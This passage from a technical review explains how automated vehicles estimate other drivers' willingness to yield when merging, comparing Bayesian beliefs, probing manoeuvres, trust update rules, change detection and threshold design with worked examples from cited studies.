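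In TGLD, a high trust value for a human driver who closes the gap does not by itself make the planner expect that driver to yield. The planner uses the value to weight the driver's interests in a group total, and it models the driver's style and likely response separately. A system that treated the value as a probability of yielding would expect the driver to yield.

The researchers tested the system with 36 drivers in a 360-degree simulator at Tsinghua University. A questionnaire had classed 18 of them as aggressive and 18 as defensive. An automated vehicle on the ramp switched on its left indicator, and each driver in the main lane decided whether to let it in. Afterwards the drivers pulled over and answered a questionnaire about their trust in automation, which gave 21 high-trust and 15 low-trust cases.

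Among defensive drivers with high trust, the median of the smallest time headway in each merge was 2.44 seconds. Among defensive drivers with low trust, the headway fell as low as 0.84 seconds. When drivers were aggressive and had low trust, the automated vehicle slowed markedly, and jerk peaked at 2.47 m/s³.

The planner was then tested with and without the trust mechanism in identical merges. With trust, average speeds were 13 to 15 m/s instead of 11 to 13 m/s (*p* < 0.001), and maximum jerk was lower (*p* = 0.002). A *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the mechanism had no effect. The smallest headway did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.157), and no vehicles collided.

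These results favour the planner as a whole, but they do not validate the trust estimate. The split into high and low trust came from the questionnaire, and the researchers do not compare its answers with the values the software computed while driving. The planner also rewards the automated vehicle for moving predictably, which may account for some of the improvement. The result of *p* = 0.157 does not demonstrate equal safety, because a modest difference in headway could easily be missed with only 36 drivers.

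A prediction also depends on whether the software accounts for its own vehicle's plans. If it ignores the ramp vehicle when predicting the neighbour's path, it will never predict that the neighbour yields in response to a merge. Predicting the neighbour's reaction to each path the ramp vehicle might take may instead overestimate how willing the neighbour is to yield, because the software assumes that other drivers will adapt to avoid a collision.

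*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* reports examples of this bias in on-ramp tests. Three of the comparison planners took the vehicle's own path into account, and they collided in 15%, 20% and 25% of their runs. The researchers attribute these collisions to the planners overestimating how cooperative the approaching car was. Each planner had only 20 runs, so the ranking among the three means little.

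### A belief over hidden driver types

A vehicle can start from a short list of driver types and use a neighbour's behaviour to estimate the probability that the neighbour is each type. This set of probabilities is the vehicle's *belief*. Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues used a simple form of this method in *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2019), with two types, a driver who yields to merging vehicles and one who ignores them until they have merged.

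At each time step, the software simulates the neighbour forward from its last known state, once as a yielding driver and once as an ignoring driver. It then compares both results with the neighbour's actual motion. If *b* is the old probability that the driver yields, and *L*₁ and *L*₀ measure how well the yielding and ignoring types fit the new observation, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

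new *b* = *L*₁*b* / (*L*₁*b* + *L*₀(1 − *b*)).

In one update of the running example, the partner is travelling at 30 m/s and the ramp vehicle starts with *b* = 0.5. Suppose a yielding driver brakes at 2 m/s² and an ignoring driver holds 30 m/s. After one second, the yielding driver would be doing 28 m/s and have covered 29 m, while the ignoring driver would be doing 30 m/s and have covered 30 m. The sensors measure 28.5 m/s and 29.2 m.

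Bouton and colleagues model the errors in speed and position as normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 m/s and 1 m. The fit is then e^(−(speed error² + position error²)/2), leaving out a constant that cancels.

| Type | Speed error | Position error | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yields | 0.5 m/s | 0.2 m | e^(−0.145) = 0.865 |
| Ignores | 1.5 m/s | 0.8 m | e^(−1.445) = 0.236 |

The new belief that the neighbour will yield is 0.865 × 0.5 / (0.865 × 0.5 + 0.236 × 0.5) = 0.79. If the neighbour's behaviour over the next second were equally strong evidence of yielding, the belief would rise to 0.93, above the 0.875 needed to merge ahead under the payoff table. By then the ramp vehicle would have covered 40 m, and stopping would require braking at 3.3 m/s².

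The smaller the assumed deviation, the faster the belief changes. With 0.5 m/s and 0.5 m instead of 1 m/s and 1 m, the same observation would raise the belief from 0.5 to 0.995. Bouton and colleagues point out that with no allowance for deviation, a single observation would push it to 0 or 1. Real drivers do not follow a formula that exactly, so a small allowance makes the vehicle more confident than the evidence justifies.

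The result also depends on the starting belief. From 0.2, the observation in the example would raise the belief only to 0.48, and from 0.7 it would raise it to 0.90. In the drone recordings used in *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026), the new follower refused to yield at least once in 79.4% of lane changes made to get around a crash, compared with 28.6% of other mandatory lane changes and 21.7% of optional ones. These figures can't be used directly as starting beliefs, because a driver who refused at one moment may have yielded at another, but they suggest that a vehicle should start from a lower belief near a crash than on an ordinary ramp.

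The estimate can also be wrong because the list of types is incomplete. Bayes' rule divides probability only among the listed types, even if none of them fits the behaviour well. Suppose the partner's driver intends to yield but takes 1.5 seconds to react. After one second, the car has covered 30 m at a steady 30 m/s, exactly as it would with an ignoring driver, and the belief in yielding falls from 0.5 to 0.08. If the list also includes a driver who yields after a delay, and all three types start at one third, the total probability of a yield, immediate or delayed, is 0.52 after the same second.

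Bouton and colleagues tested their belief in simulated dense traffic, with 10 to 14 cars on a 150 m main lane, moving at around 5 m/s with some gaps under 2 m. Each driver had a cooperation level between 0 and 1. A driver at level 1 slowed if the merging vehicle was on course to reach the merge point first, a driver at level 0.5 slowed only if the merging vehicle would take less than half as long to get there, and a driver at level 0 ignored it. A reinforcement learning program controlled the merging vehicle. When the researchers trained it in dense traffic from the start, it learned to sit still on the ramp, which avoided collisions but never completed the merge, so they started the training in lighter traffic.

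Each version then drove 1,000 merges. The program given only positions and speeds collided in about 2% of them. Adding the belief cut this to around 0.6%, about the same as for a program given the drivers' true cooperation levels.

The researchers also tested planners that simulated possible futures before each move and made a fixed assumption about every driver. The planner that assumed nobody would cooperate was the slowest to merge and most often failed to merge within 50 seconds, which counted as a deadlock. The planner that assumed everybody would cooperate merged fastest. All these planners collided far more often than the learning programs, which also had many fewer deadlocks.

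The results show that a vehicle can use a belief about drivers' intentions in place of direct knowledge of them when its model of those drivers is right. The simulated drivers followed the same equations that the software used to interpret them. The only mismatch was that their cooperation levels varied continuously, while the software considered only 0 and 1.

Later researchers made the types more realistic. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving*, track a separate belief for each of up to five neighbours. In their model, a cautious driver aims for a speed below that of a vehicle trying to merge ahead, and an aggressive driver aims for a speed above it. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) drops the assumption that a driver's type stays fixed. In its simulation, the same driver meets the robot in 20 merges in a row and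 adapts between and during them. The robot follows these changes with a *particle filter*, which keeps many guesses about the driver and gives more weight to those that match what the driver does. The 20 merges give the robot far more behaviour to learn from than a vehicle would see in a few seconds with a stranger.

### Probing: a small move to see the response

The ramp vehicle's belief about its partner's driver type changes only when the types would behave differently in the present situation. In the running example, suppose the merge point is at the end of the ramp, 100 m ahead. At 20 m/s the ramp vehicle is 5 seconds away from it. The partner's front bumper is 135 m away, including the 30 m gap and a 5 m car length, so at 30 m/s it will arrive in 4.5 seconds. Under Bouton and colleagues' rule, even a fully cooperative driver doesn't slow for a vehicle that will arrive second. As long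 as both vehicles hold their speed, cooperative and uncooperative drivers behave the same way, so the ramp vehicle can't learn which type its partner is.

The vehicle can speed up to test whether its partner will yield, a move called a *probe*. If it accelerates at 2 m/s², after about 1.3 seconds it is doing 22.6 m/s and is on course to reach the merge point at the same moment as the partner. Only a cooperative driver would then start to brake, so the partner's reaction is evidence.

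The probe also makes yielding easier. After 1.3 seconds, the partner would have to brake at 1.5 m/s² to match the ramp vehicle's speed, compared with 2.9 m/s² if the ramp vehicle had held 20 m/s. But if the partner does not yield, the ramp vehicle must brake at 3.5 m/s² to stop before the end of the lane, compared with 2.7 m/s² without the probe.

Zhu and colleagues show that similar moves can emerge without a rule telling the vehicle to probe. Their planner takes into account how the neighbour might react to each manoeuvre and how each reaction would change its belief about the neighbour. In one simulated ramp merge, the vehicle accelerated after 0.8 seconds, although this took it away from its preferred speed. The neighbour yielded, the belief settled on "cautious", and at 5.2 seconds the vehicle was merging ahead without braking.

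On a simulated highway, the vehicle edged towards the next lane and the neighbour sped up to close the gap. The vehicle's belief about the neighbour converged on "aggressive", so it stayed in its lane until the neighbour had passed, then changed lanes. The planner is still too slow for a real car. On a laptop processor, it typically took 0.3 to 0.65 seconds to make a decision that it had to update every 0.2 seconds, even after a neural network had made most of the lane and position choices in advance.

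*Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, 2026) makes the search for information an explicit goal. The vehicle's belief has an upper level for a driver's intent, such as aggressive, neutral or cooperative, and a lower level for the ways the driver might carry out that intent. A cooperative driver might slow down gradually or brake suddenly. The software updates both levels with Bayes' rule at every step, so a sudden stop can raise the probability of "cooperative" even if the software had rated a gradual stop more likely.

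The planner measures its uncertainty as *entropy*, the sum of −*p* ln *p* over the possibilities. Three equally likely intents have an entropy of 1.10. If one intent has a probability of 0.9 and the other two 0.05 each, the entropy is 0.39. For each plausible combination of intent and driving mode, the planner looks for accelerations that should reduce the entropy while keeping the vehicle's motion close to a pattern that encourages cooperation.

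For safety, the planner simulates 100 futures and requires the average cost of the worst five to stay below a set value. It then averages the accelerations for the different combinations, weighted by their probabilities. If it should speed up ahead of a cooperative driver but brake for an aggressive one, the average may suit neither.

In 500 simulated lane merges per planner, the probing planner succeeded in 96%, compared with 82% to 92% for three others. It merged in 2.03 seconds on average, compared with 4.72 to 6.80 seconds for the others, and left a smaller gap to other vehicles, 7.6 m compared with 8.1 to 9.8 m. The researchers describe the smaller gap as deliberate, because the limit on the worst outcomes still applied.

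The simulated human drivers responded to probes in a fixed, predictable way, which makes it easiest to learn from their responses. Chakravarty and colleagues also report that the method sometimes failed in dense, very fast traffic, where the vehicle had little room for a useful probe, misjudged aggressive drivers and in some cases crashed. A highway ramp at rush hour can combine high speed with little space, so probing may work least well in the most difficult merges.

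A vehicle also has to know when to stop probing. Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, treat the driver's character as a point on a continuous scale. They measure how well the vehicle knows it by *clarity*, which is 1/(1 + variance), where variance is the spread of the vehicle's remaining guesses. As the variance halves from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, clarity rises from 0.5 to 0.67, 0.8 and 0.89. The planner penalises low clarity, so each gain is worth less than the last, and the vehicle gradually turns from learning to merging without a fixed switching point.

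In 500 simulated merges per method, a planner that accounts for its uncertainty about the other driver succeeded in 94.6% and collided in 1.2%. The closest competitor, an older probing planner, succeeded in 92.6% and collided in 1.4%, a difference of one collision. A separate experiment of 2,880 merges and intersection crossings gives stronger evidence that accounting for uncertainty matters. The full planner collided in 0.9% of runs, while a version that treated its best guess about the driver as certain collided in 5.6%. A version with a fixed safety margin collided in only 0.5%, but took 7.9 seconds on average, compared with 5.6 seconds for the full planner.

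These tests involved only two vehicles, and the driver's character stayed the same throughout each encounter. On a real road, a probe can change the behaviour it is meant to reveal. A driver who would have let the ramp vehicle in may speed up on seeing it accelerate, and a driver who does not want to yield may brake to avoid a crash. The vehicle then records cooperation, but the braking shows only that this driver will avoid a collision at that distance. The simulated drivers in these studies follow formulas, so the experiments cannot show how often people react in these ways.

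### How other drivers read the vehicle's own movements

A probe works only if the other driver notices the vehicle's movement and responds to it. That driver is also judging the vehicle, so confusing movement may draw an unhelpful response from someone who would have yielded.

Goto and Eder (2023), in *Would You Trust a Vehicle Merging Into Your Lane?*, studied how drivers judge an automated vehicle trying to merge in front of them. "Trust" here is again a person's rating of a vehicle, on a scale from 0 to 10. In a virtual-reality simulator, 25 people with UK or EU driving licences drove in a slow main-lane queue, about 10 m behind a car doing 4.4 m/s. In the next lane, the automated vehicle matched the speed of the traffic, switched on its indicator and tried to merge. Each person drove twelve scenarios, which varied the vehicle's position beside the gap, how hard it braked to drop back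 from the car in front, how long it waited before braking and how much lane it had.

Drivers trusted the vehicle significantly more when it braked gently, at 0.5 m/s², than when it braked at 2 m/s² (*p* = 0.013). When it braked gently, they trusted it less if it waited three seconds after indicating than if it waited one second.

Drivers rated vehicles that braked gently significantly lower with 100 m of merging lane than with 200 m, although the researchers had expected them to be more forgiving when the lane was about to end. Braking gently also took the longest. Drivers seem to want a merging vehicle to be considerate when there is time, but otherwise prompt.

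The automated vehicle's position affected whether main-lane drivers let it in, though it had no clear effect on their ratings. Drivers refused significantly more often when the vehicle was closer to them than to the car ahead. A planner could wrongly classify these drivers as uncooperative, when they might have yielded if the vehicle had been positioned differently.

TGLD builds a related idea into the automated vehicle's own decisions. One term in its calculation rewards the vehicle for being predictable, measured as the gap in probability between its most likely and second most likely actions. The term is 0.65 if those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.15, but only 0.05 if they are 0.5 and 0.45.

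This creates a problem for probing. A vehicle can learn something about another driver by making small, tentative moves towards a gap, but that driver may take them for hesitation. Goto and Eder did not test probes, so how drivers would rate them is unknown. Their drivers were also moving slowly, and a three-second wait at 4.4 m/s uses up only 13 m of lane. The ramp vehicle in the running example would cover 60 m in that time, so it has to make its intention clear much sooner.

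## How judgements are combined into a trust value over time

A single observation of a partner is weak evidence, so a vehicle judges the partner many times and combines the judgements into one trust value. The formula that combines them, the *update rule*, determines how quickly trust rises and falls and how much older judgements count.

Below, *e* is the latest judgement, which is 1 if the neighbour cooperated and 0 if it refused. The first three rules also accept values in between, so a classifier that estimates a 0.7 probability of yielding can supply *e* = 0.7.

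### Four update rules

The simplest rule is an *exponential average*, which Pan and colleagues use in Trust-MARL:

*T*′ = (1 − *a*)*T* + *a*·*e*.

Here *T* is the old trust value, *T*′ is the new one, and *a*, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the latest judgement. With *a* = 0.1, each judgement loses a tenth of its remaining weight at every later step, so less than half is left after seven steps. The vehicle stores only one number per neighbour, which does not show how much evidence it is based on. A value of 0.5 could mean that the neighbour is a stranger or that it has cooperated half the time for a minute.

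*Evidence counts* distinguish those two cases. If a neighbour has cooperated *r* times and refused *s* times, its trust value is (*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2). Seven cooperations and one refusal give 8/10, or 0.8. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed this formula for rating strangers who trade online.

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *A General Trust Framework for Multi-Agent Systems*, reach the same number through *subjective logic*, a method of reasoning that treats missing evidence as a quantity of its own. It splits the counts into three parts that add up to 1:

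- belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2)
- disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2)
- uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2)

The trust value is the belief plus half of the uncertainty. A stranger has an uncertainty of 1 and a trust value of 0.5. A driver with 50 cooperative steps and 50 refusals also has a trust value of 0.5, but an uncertainty of only 0.02.

*Discounted counts* let old evidence fade. At each step, the software multiplies both totals by a fade factor *γ* below 1 before it adds the new judgement:

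*R*′ = *γR* + *e*, *P*′ = *γP* + (1 − *e*), *T* = *R*/(*R* + *P* + *h*).

The constant *h* stands for missing evidence, like the 2 in the previous formula. *Trust-Aware Resilient Control and Coordination of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of this rule in which a roadside coordinator holds a trust value for every CAV near an intersection. Uncertainty adds nothing to the trust value in this formula, so a newcomer starts at 0.

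The fourth rule is Bayesian updating over fixed driver types, which repeats the previous section's one-step calculation. Suppose a yielding driver cooperates at a given step with probability 0.9 and a non-yielding driver with probability 0.3, since drivers also slow down for other reasons. Each cooperative step then multiplies the odds that the driver is the yielding type by 0.9/0.3 = 3, and each refusal multiplies them by 0.1/0.7 = 1/7.

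### The same thirteen steps under each rule

Suppose the ramp vehicle judges its partner cooperative in ten steps and then sees three refusals in a row. The average and the evidence counts start at 0.5, the discounted counts start at 0, and the two types start equally likely.

| Rule | After 10 cooperative steps | After 1 refusal | After 2 refusals | After 3 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential average, *a* = 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
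| Evidence counts | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Discounted counts, *γ* = 0.8, *h* = 2 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Two fixed types | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | 0.99 |

With a trust threshold of 0.5, only the discounted counts would have made the ramp vehicle guarded by the end. Trust under the two-type rule barely changes because ten cooperative steps raise the odds that the partner is cooperative to about 59,000 to 1. Three refusals divide those odds by 343, which leaves about 172 to 1.

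The rules' trust values are not on a common scale. The two-type rule gives the probability that the driver is the yielding type. Such a driver still refuses in one step out of ten, so a value of 0.99 means a probability of about 0.9 that the next step is cooperative. With the settings in the table, the discounted counts cannot exceed 0.71, because fading limits *R* to 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 and 5/7 is 0.71. A vehicle using these counts that required a trust value of 0.875, the break-even probability from the payoff table, would never merge ahead of anyone. Changing the update rule therefore requires resetting the trust threshold.

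### Why a long good record hides a refusal

The rules differ even more after a longer record. The next table gives the number of consecutive refusals needed to bring the trust value below 0.5.

| Rule | After 10 cooperative steps | After 100 cooperative steps |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential average | 5 | 7 |
| Evidence counts | 11 | 101 |
| Discounted counts | 2 | 2 |
| Two fixed types | 6 | 57 |

When trust is calculated from evidence counts, a refusal lowers the trust value *T* by *T*/(*n* + 3), where *n* is the number of earlier judgements. The first refusal lowers *T* by 0.07 after ten cooperative steps and by 0.01 after a hundred.

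That would be correct if each driver had a fixed tendency to cooperate, since three refusals in 103 steps would then mean very little. ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, call this assumption unacceptable for many real settings because the observed party may change state. Drivers often do. Someone who has left a generous gap for a minute may notice an exit coming up and close it.

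Cheng and colleagues produced the effect in a simulated *platoon*, a line of connected vehicles that follow one another at a constant spacing. The lead vehicle broadcasts the target speed and spacing, and the others regularly report their own motion. One, two or three of the ten vehicles, in random positions behind the leader, were attackers that injected false acceleration data.

Each vehicle checked its neighbour's messages against its own sensors. It added 1 to *r* if the neighbour passed three tests throughout a short time window, and otherwise added 1 to *s*.

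1. The reported spacing had to be close both to the spacing the leader had requested and to the spacing the sensors measured.
2. The reported speed had to pass the same two comparisons.
3. The jerk, estimated from successive messages, had to be small and to match what the neighbour's sensors showed.

In the simpler version, only the vehicle directly ahead did the checking, while in the other, the vehicles ahead and behind both did. They sent their judgements to a central authority, which gave less weight to judgements from vehicles with low trust values. The authority stored each vehicle's record at the end of a trip and carried it over to the next one.

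In a test over six trips, vehicles that attacked at the start of the first trip, before they had a record, lost trust very quickly. Vehicle 9, which had a good record, lost trust slowly when it attacked in the fifth trip. Vehicle 3, which already had a bad record, lost a lot of trust when it attacked in the sixth. In another test, three neighbouring attackers began with a stored trust value of 0.05 and behaved well. All three regained trust slowly, and the middle one was the slowest because both of its judges were also distrusted.

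These results come from synthetic acceleration data and assume that sensors are always accurate. They are trust curves, with no detection rate or false-alarm count, and they concern honest reporting, not yielding. But the same check works in a merge. If a main-lane CAV accepts a request for a gap and its measured speed is still 30 m/s a second later, the ramp vehicle can record a failure without interpreting the driver's intentions.

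Vehicle 9 is the worrying case for a merging vehicle because it really did attack, as the newcomers did, but its good record delayed the response.

### Fading

ElSalamouny and colleagues illustrate fading with five good outcomes followed by a bad one. Plain counts predict a good outcome with probability 0.86 after the five good outcomes and 0.75 after the bad one. With a fade factor of 0.5, the probabilities are 0.75 and just under 0.50, so a single bad outcome cancels most of the record.

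However, fading limits how much confidence the software can build up. A fade factor of 0.9 limits the total evidence to ten steps' worth, however long the vehicle watches. ElSalamouny and colleagues report a rule of thumb for choosing the factor, 1 − 1/*m*, where *m* is the rough number of observations over which behaviour stays the same. A factor of 0.8 corresponds to five observations. They add that the rule comes with no way to estimate *m*, and they find that the accuracy of fading depends heavily on how stable the behaviour is.

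The Bayesian rule can also fade old evidence if the software uses a *hidden Markov model*, which assumes that a driver sometimes switches between hidden types. In the thirteen-step example, if the driver has a 5% chance of switching type at each step, the belief reaches 0.97 after ten cooperative steps, then falls to 0.64, 0.20 and 0.04 with the three refusals. With fixed types, it was still 0.99 after the refusals. The assumed chance of switching keeps the belief far enough from certainty that a few refusals can still change it.

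### Heavier penalties

A rule can also give refusals more weight than cooperative steps. If a refusal counts five times as much in the example's discounted counts, one refusal after ten cooperative steps lowers the trust value from 0.69 to 0.34, the same value three ordinary refusals would produce. The vehicle then needs four cooperative steps to bring the value back above 0.5.

Penalties work best together with fading. Fading limits *R* to 5, so any penalty weight above 2 lets one refusal bring the value below 0.5, however long the good record. Without fading, one refusal after 100 cooperative steps would need a weight above 98 to do the same. Ahmad and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove that a CAV that breaks a safety rule loses its trusted status at the next update, provided the penalty is large enough.

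Their penalties depend on which check a vehicle fails. A CAV earns 0.6 for each check it passes. It loses 1000 if vehicles that should be able to see it do not report it, 100 if its reported starting position is inconsistent, 50 if its reported motion is physically impossible, and 1 if it breaks a rule on spacing, merging or speed. The largest penalty is for the strongest sign that the vehicle is fake and exists only in messages. A human driver who fails to yield would get the smallest penalty.

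Cheng and colleagues also suggest penalising dangerous behaviour more, and Abasıkeleş-Turgut (2026), in *IPEK*, develops this idea for vehicles that report road hazards. "Trust" there is one vehicle's estimate of whether another's reports are true. A correct report raises the trust value by a fraction *α* of its distance from 1, and a false report lowers it by a fraction *β* of its current value. Both fractions are larger for more important events.

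| Event | *α* | *β* | False reports that bring trust from 0.5 to below 0.1 | Correct reports to return from 0.1 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.030 | 0.054 | 29 | 20 |
| Critical | 0.135 | 0.668 | 2 | 5 |

One false report about a critical event lowers a vehicle's trust value from 0.8 to 0.265. The vehicle then needs 43 correct reports about minor events, or nine about critical ones, to return to 0.8. For merging, a refusal could similarly count more when the ramp vehicle has 40 m of lane left than when it has 200 m. The remaining lane length is easy to measure, so the penalty would not require guessing the driver's character.

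Heavy penalties also lower the trust values of honest neighbours. In IPEK, a vehicle whose reports are misjudged 5% of the time drifts towards a trust value of 0.79 on critical events and 0.91 on minor ones. With equal rewards and penalties, it would drift towards 0.95. A yes/no label for yielding is probably wrong far more often, because many drivers brake for other reasons, so the same penalties would leave many cooperative drivers with low values.

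In *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off among simulated CAVs that share sensor detections. An attacker reported one nonexistent object and described everything else correctly. An existing estimator that pools all of a vehicle's reports into one trust value caught 11% of the attackers and wrongly flagged 10% of honest vehicles. Quadrupling the estimator's penalty raised those figures to 36% and 32%.

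Penalising failures more heavily also slows recovery. *Day-to-Day Traffic Network Modeling under Route-Guidance Misinformation* (Ka and Ukkusuri, 2026) combines fading with heavier penalties in a model of travellers' trust in route guidance. This is a different sense of "trust" from trust between vehicles, but the same mathematics applies. With a fade factor of 0.95, a traveller who has lost all trust after a long run of bad guidance needs 14 accurate days to return to 0.5 if failures and successes weigh the same, and 35 days if failures weigh five times as much, as in the paper's simulations.

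At ten updates a second, those recovery times would be 1.4 and 3.5 seconds, in which a ramp vehicle at 20 m/s covers 28 m and 70 m. After a few sensor errors early in the merge, the vehicle could travel most of the lane before the trust value recovered.

### Change detection

Fading and penalties both change how much each judgement counts, whereas *change detection* separately tests whether the neighbour has recently begun to behave differently. Liu and colleagues use the cumulative sum, a statistic from the 1950s. This score starts at 0, rises with every bad event and falls with every good one, but never drops below 0, so a good record cannot build up credit against later failures.

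With the probabilities of the two-type example, each refusal adds ln 7 = 1.95 to the score and each cooperative step subtracts ln 3 = 1.10. The score cannot fall below 0, so it is 0 after either ten or a hundred cooperative steps. Three refusals in a row then raise it to 1.95, 3.89 and 5.84. If the alarm threshold is 3, the second refusal triggers the alarm in both cases.

The threshold is hard to choose. A yielding driver with a stray refusal in one step out of ten would set off this alarm about once every hundred updates, or every ten seconds at ten updates a second. A threshold of 5 would give far fewer false alarms but would not trigger until the third refusal. Liu and colleagues set their threshold using recordings without attacks, so that only a chosen share of these recordings triggers an alarm.

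In their system, called SABER, an alarm starts a closer check of the suspicious reports against what other vehicles see, rather than lowering the trust value directly. The check includes contradictions stored before the alarm, so the value then drops quickly. SABER caught every attacker that invented an object and wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest vehicles. When attackers concealed a real object, it caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 3.5% of honest vehicles, while the pooled estimator caught 97% and wrongly flagged 14.5%. The attacks in this comparison lasted ten frames, and Liu and colleagues note that attacks of one or two frames may end before the alarm sounds.

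Change detection needs a record of past behaviour to compare against, and a merge may offer only a few seconds of evidence. Fading, which gives older judgements less weight, is therefore probably the better first choice for a neighbour the vehicle has only just met. Change detection becomes more useful once the two have driven near each other for some time, because it can pick up a change in behaviour that a long record would otherwise hide.

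### Starting values

When a vehicle first meets a neighbour, its trust estimate is just the starting value. Trust-MARL and IPEK start at 0.5, and Ahmad and colleagues start at 0. Cheng and colleagues use a stored record if they have one and 0.5 otherwise. The next table assumes an exponential average with *a* = 0.1, ten updates a second, and a partner that cooperates at every step.

| Starting value | Steps to reach 0.875 | Lane used at 20 m/s |
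|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 m |
| 0.5 | 14 | 28 m |
| 0.8, from a good record | 5 | 10 m |

Starting at 0 uses 12 m more of the lane than starting at 0.5. That may be acceptable at an intersection where CAVs report their positions from 300 m away, as in Ahmad and colleagues' simulations, but it matters more on a ramp with 100 m left, where the vehicle may have to begin braking before its trust value has risen far enough. The high starting value uses less of the lane if the record is accurate. If the driver refuses from the outset, however, the high value takes five steps to fall below 0.5, while a value that starts at 0.5 falls below it at once.

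Someone has to keep the trust records. Shahariar and Phillips (2025), in *A Survey of Security Threats and Trust Management*, describe networks in which roadside units pass reports to a central authority that registers vehicles and blacklists the worst offenders. They caution that a trustworthy vehicle may not stay trustworthy. They also list anonymous communication as a requirement of such networks, but anonymity is hard to combine with a permanent record. Jøsang and Ismail point out that a participant can also shed a bad reputation by changing its name. HVs usually send no messages, so such a system would have no record for most of the drivers a merging CAV meets.

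A starting value could also come from location. *Trust as a Field* (Islam and Agarwal, 2026) proposes a map that assigns a trust value to every point on a road segment at every moment. The value at a point is a weighted average of the trust values of the vehicles around it. A vehicle at distance *d* has the weight e^(−*d*²/(2*σ*²)), where *σ* sets how far its influence reaches. The paper takes each vehicle's trust value as given.

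In simulations of a 1,000 m lane with 35 vehicles, a single distrusted vehicle appeared on the map as a narrow band of low trust that moved along with it. In a traffic jam, the band was wider and lasted longer because the vehicle stayed in one place. Islam and Agarwal also reconstructed a map from readings by simulated roadside units 200 m apart. A neural network that used only the readings had a typical error of 0.055, compared with 0.039 for one that also accounted for vehicles carrying their trust values with them.

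A CAV could use the map's value at a stranger's position as its first estimate, but that value would depend on how nearby vehicles had behaved. Suppose a vehicle with a trust value of 0.2 has two others, each with 0.9, at 50 m and 100 m ahead of it. With *σ* = 50 m, the map shows 0.50 at the first vehicle's position. A driver who had done nothing wrong would start at 0.50 after pulling up alongside that vehicle, but would start higher 100 m further on. A map averaged over weeks instead of moments might be more useful, since it could show on which ramps main-lane drivers tend to make room.

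### The update interval

Trust-MARL's CAVs exchange data ten times a second, and Ahmad and colleagues assume updates every few milliseconds. IPEK's central authority updates every 50 seconds, which is often enough for a blacklist but far too slow for a merge.

The interval between updates changes the effect of the other settings. In an exponential average with *a* = 0.1, the weight of a judgement halves after 6.6 updates, which takes two thirds of a second at ten updates a second and five and a half minutes at IPEK's update rate. To keep the memory the same when the interval Δ changes, a designer can fix a memory time *τ* in seconds and set *a* = 1 − e^(−Δ/*τ*). With a memory time of 2 seconds, *a* is 0.05 for updates every 0.1 seconds and 0.39 for updates every second.

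More frequent updates do not bring proportionally more evidence. At ten updates a second, a driver who brakes once for one second produces ten cooperative labels from a single decision. The counts and the Bayesian rule treat these labels as independent. In the two-type example, the ten labels would raise the odds to 59,000 to 1, even though the driver may have braked for the car ahead. One remedy is to update once a second, and another is to count each label as a tenth of a step.

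### One threshold or two

Trust-MARL compares the trust value with a single threshold. A CAV cooperates, for example by opening a gap, if the value is at or above the threshold, and otherwise takes a conservative option such as keeping its lane. When the value hovers near the threshold, the CAV can switch repeatedly between the two. Suppose a partner's braking is so slight that the label alternates between 1 and 0. With *a* = 0.1, the trust value ends up alternating between 0.53 and 0.47. With a threshold of 0.5 and ten updates a second, the CAV switches ten times a second, and each switch may alter its acceleration and jolt the passengers.

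Two thresholds prevent this flicker. If the CAV begins to cooperate only above 0.6 and stops only below 0.4, the alternating partner never makes it switch. Between the thresholds, the CAV keeps its previous behaviour, so at a value of 0.5 it may be either cooperative or guarded. The CAV reacts later as a result. In the thirteen-step example, it would take five refusals for the exponential average to fall below 0.5 and seven to fall below 0.4, a difference of 0.2 seconds or 4 m of lane.

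Ahmad and colleagues also set two thresholds, 0.1 and 0.9, but use them to decide how strongly to respond. Other CAVs take extra precautions around any vehicle whose trust is below 0.9, and the coordinator can reorder the queue when enough vehicles have fallen to 0.1 or lower.

IPEK prevents flicker by having the central authority exclude a vehicle only if its trust value stays below 0.39 for three updates in a row. At 50 seconds per update, that takes at least 100 seconds from the first low value. At ten updates a second, the same rule would add only 0.2 seconds, so it would suit a merge as well as two thresholds would.

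### One value or one per situation

A neighbour can be reliable in one respect and not in another. Suppose a car has kept a steady distance for 100 steps and then three times refuses to open a gap. If the ramp vehicle keeps one set of counts for everything, the car's trust value is 101/105, or 0.96. If it keeps separate counts for merging, the value is 1/5, or 0.2. The separate value is a better guide to the merge, because steady car-following reveals little about willingness to give way.

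Liu and colleagues tested the same choice in SABER, which keeps a separate trust value for each object a vehicle reports once those reports look suspicious. Replacing these with one shared value per vehicle cut detection from 90% to 69% for concealed objects and from 100% to 75% for invented ones. The shared version raised slightly fewer false alarms at the threshold used for these figures, but more when they adjusted the thresholds so that both versions caught at least 90% of attackers.

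The drawback of separate values is that each rests on less evidence. A vehicle that starts every one at 0.5 ignores what it has learned elsewhere. As a compromise, SABER starts each new value at the vehicle's overall trust value but gives that start only a small, fixed weight. In the example, a start of 0.96 with the weight of two observations gives 1.92/5, or 0.38, after the three refusals. The good driving still raises the value, but by less than a hundred merges in which the car gave way would.

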